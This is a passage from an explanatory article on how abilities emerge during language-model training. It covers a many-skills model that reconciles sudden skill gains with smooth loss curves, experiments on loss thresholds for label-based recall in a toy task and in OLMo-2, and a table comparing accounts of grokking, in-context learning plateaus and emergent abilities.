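If abilities appear suddenly, it may seem odd that the total loss of a language model falls so smoothly. Nam and colleagues show how the two can fit together. Their model is a sum of many skills, each with its own pair of weights $a_k$ and $b_k$. Some skills come up in the data far more often than others. If skill *k* has frequency $p_k$, its strength $u_k = a_k b_k$ follows the same logistic curve as the two-factor model, with time multiplied by $p_k$. The total loss is

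$$L(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\,(1-u_k(t))^2$$

Suppose the frequencies fall as 1/*k*² and every skill starts at a strength of 0.0001.

| Skill | Share of the starting loss | Time to reach half strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 15% | 30 |
| 9 | 0.75% | 610 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 760 |
| 11 | 0.50% | 920 |

Learning the first skill causes a large drop in the total loss. Later drops are small and overlap. Skill 10, for example, goes from 10% to 90% of full strength between times 577 and 938, and skills 9 and 11 both pass the halfway point in that interval. The total loss therefore falls smoothly, roughly as 1/√*t*, with about 6% remaining at time 760 and about 3% after four times as long.

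Nam and colleagues use this to connect sudden abilities with scaling laws, the smooth power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training time. They build on a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that these laws arise from learning many subtasks, some of which occur far more often than others. The model can also produce sudden gains as network size increases, because a network with few parameters learns only the most frequent skills.

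The loss curve can therefore be smooth even if each skill has its own plateau. But skills in the model are independent. If one skill depends on another, as with the parts of an induction head, its frequency alone won't determine the delay in learning it.

### Do abilities appear at a particular loss?

If frequency determines the order in which models learn skills, models of different sizes should learn each skill at about the same total loss, even if larger models learn it sooner. Du and colleagues had earlier reported such loss thresholds for many abilities of language models. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for these thresholds in a toy task where they could separate one ability from another.

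Each training sequence in this toy task from Berkeley follows up to 25 points moving in five dimensions. Each point moves by its own hidden rule, a fixed rotation or reflection. The sequence switches between points, and a label before each segment identifies the point. The labels change meaning from one sequence to the next. When a label reappears, the network has to continue that point's path from where it stopped.

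The first prediction after a repeated label requires the network to remember which point the label refers to. For the second prediction, the network can instead recognise the point from the position it has just seen. In a transformer with 2.4 million parameters, the second prediction improved early in training. The first stayed poor for much longer, then began to improve sharply after about 15 million training examples when there was one earlier point to recall, or 25 million when there were five. By contrast, the network learned the rule of the first point in a sequence gradually.

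To test whether the first and later predictions both use the label, Daniels and colleagues gave the trained network a wrong one. The first prediction then followed the wrong point, but later predictions were almost as good as before. The network had therefore learned two mechanisms for what looks like a single task.

They then compared four sizes of network. Larger networks acquired both abilities after fewer examples, but recall from the label appeared at a loss of about 0.065 on held-out sequences regardless of network size. The second prediction began to improve at a loss just above 0.1. In one set of tests, however, the network they call "tiny" started to recall from labels at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

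These thresholds don't show that reaching a low loss causes the ability. In Nam and colleagues' model, making all the weights learn twice as fast halves every delay, but each skill still appears at the same total loss. A shared threshold would then only mean that the networks learn things in the same order. A saddle, a shallow slope or any other cause of delay that scales this way could produce it.

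Language models show a similar gap between the two abilities. Daniels and colleagues prompted checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with two examples of English-to-Spanish translation, using the labels "X:" and "Y:" instead of the languages' names. Accuracy on the second token of the answer improved gradually, but accuracy on the first jumped around step 50,000. The gap disappeared when the prompt named the languages. Before the jump, the model could already translate, but it couldn't yet infer the task from the examples.

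Total loss may still not explain when more complex abilities appear, as Li, Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They instead track the geometry of models' internal vectors, and find the same three phases in OLMo and Pythia models of different sizes.

### The accounts side by side

| Phenomenon | What changes suddenly | Horizontal axis | Training loss at the time | Proposed cause |
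|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning plateau | Loss on predictions that need the context | Training steps | Drops, or briefly falls faster in language models | Several weak parts that amplify one another, near a saddle or on a shallow slope |
| Grokking | Accuracy on new examples | Training steps, with repeated examples | Already low | A late change from nearly fixed to changing features, often with weight decay |
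| Parity learning | Loss and accuracy | Training steps, with new examples | Drops | A weak early signal that training amplifies |
| Emergent abilities | Benchmark score | Model size | Usually falls smoothly with size | A harsh metric, too few layers, or differences between random starts |
| Many skills | Strength of a single skill | Training steps, data or model size | Falls smoothly in total | A separate delay for each skill, longer for rarer ones |
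| Loss thresholds | Recall from a label | Loss on held-out sequences | Has reached a similar level in models of different sizes | Possibly a shared order of learning |
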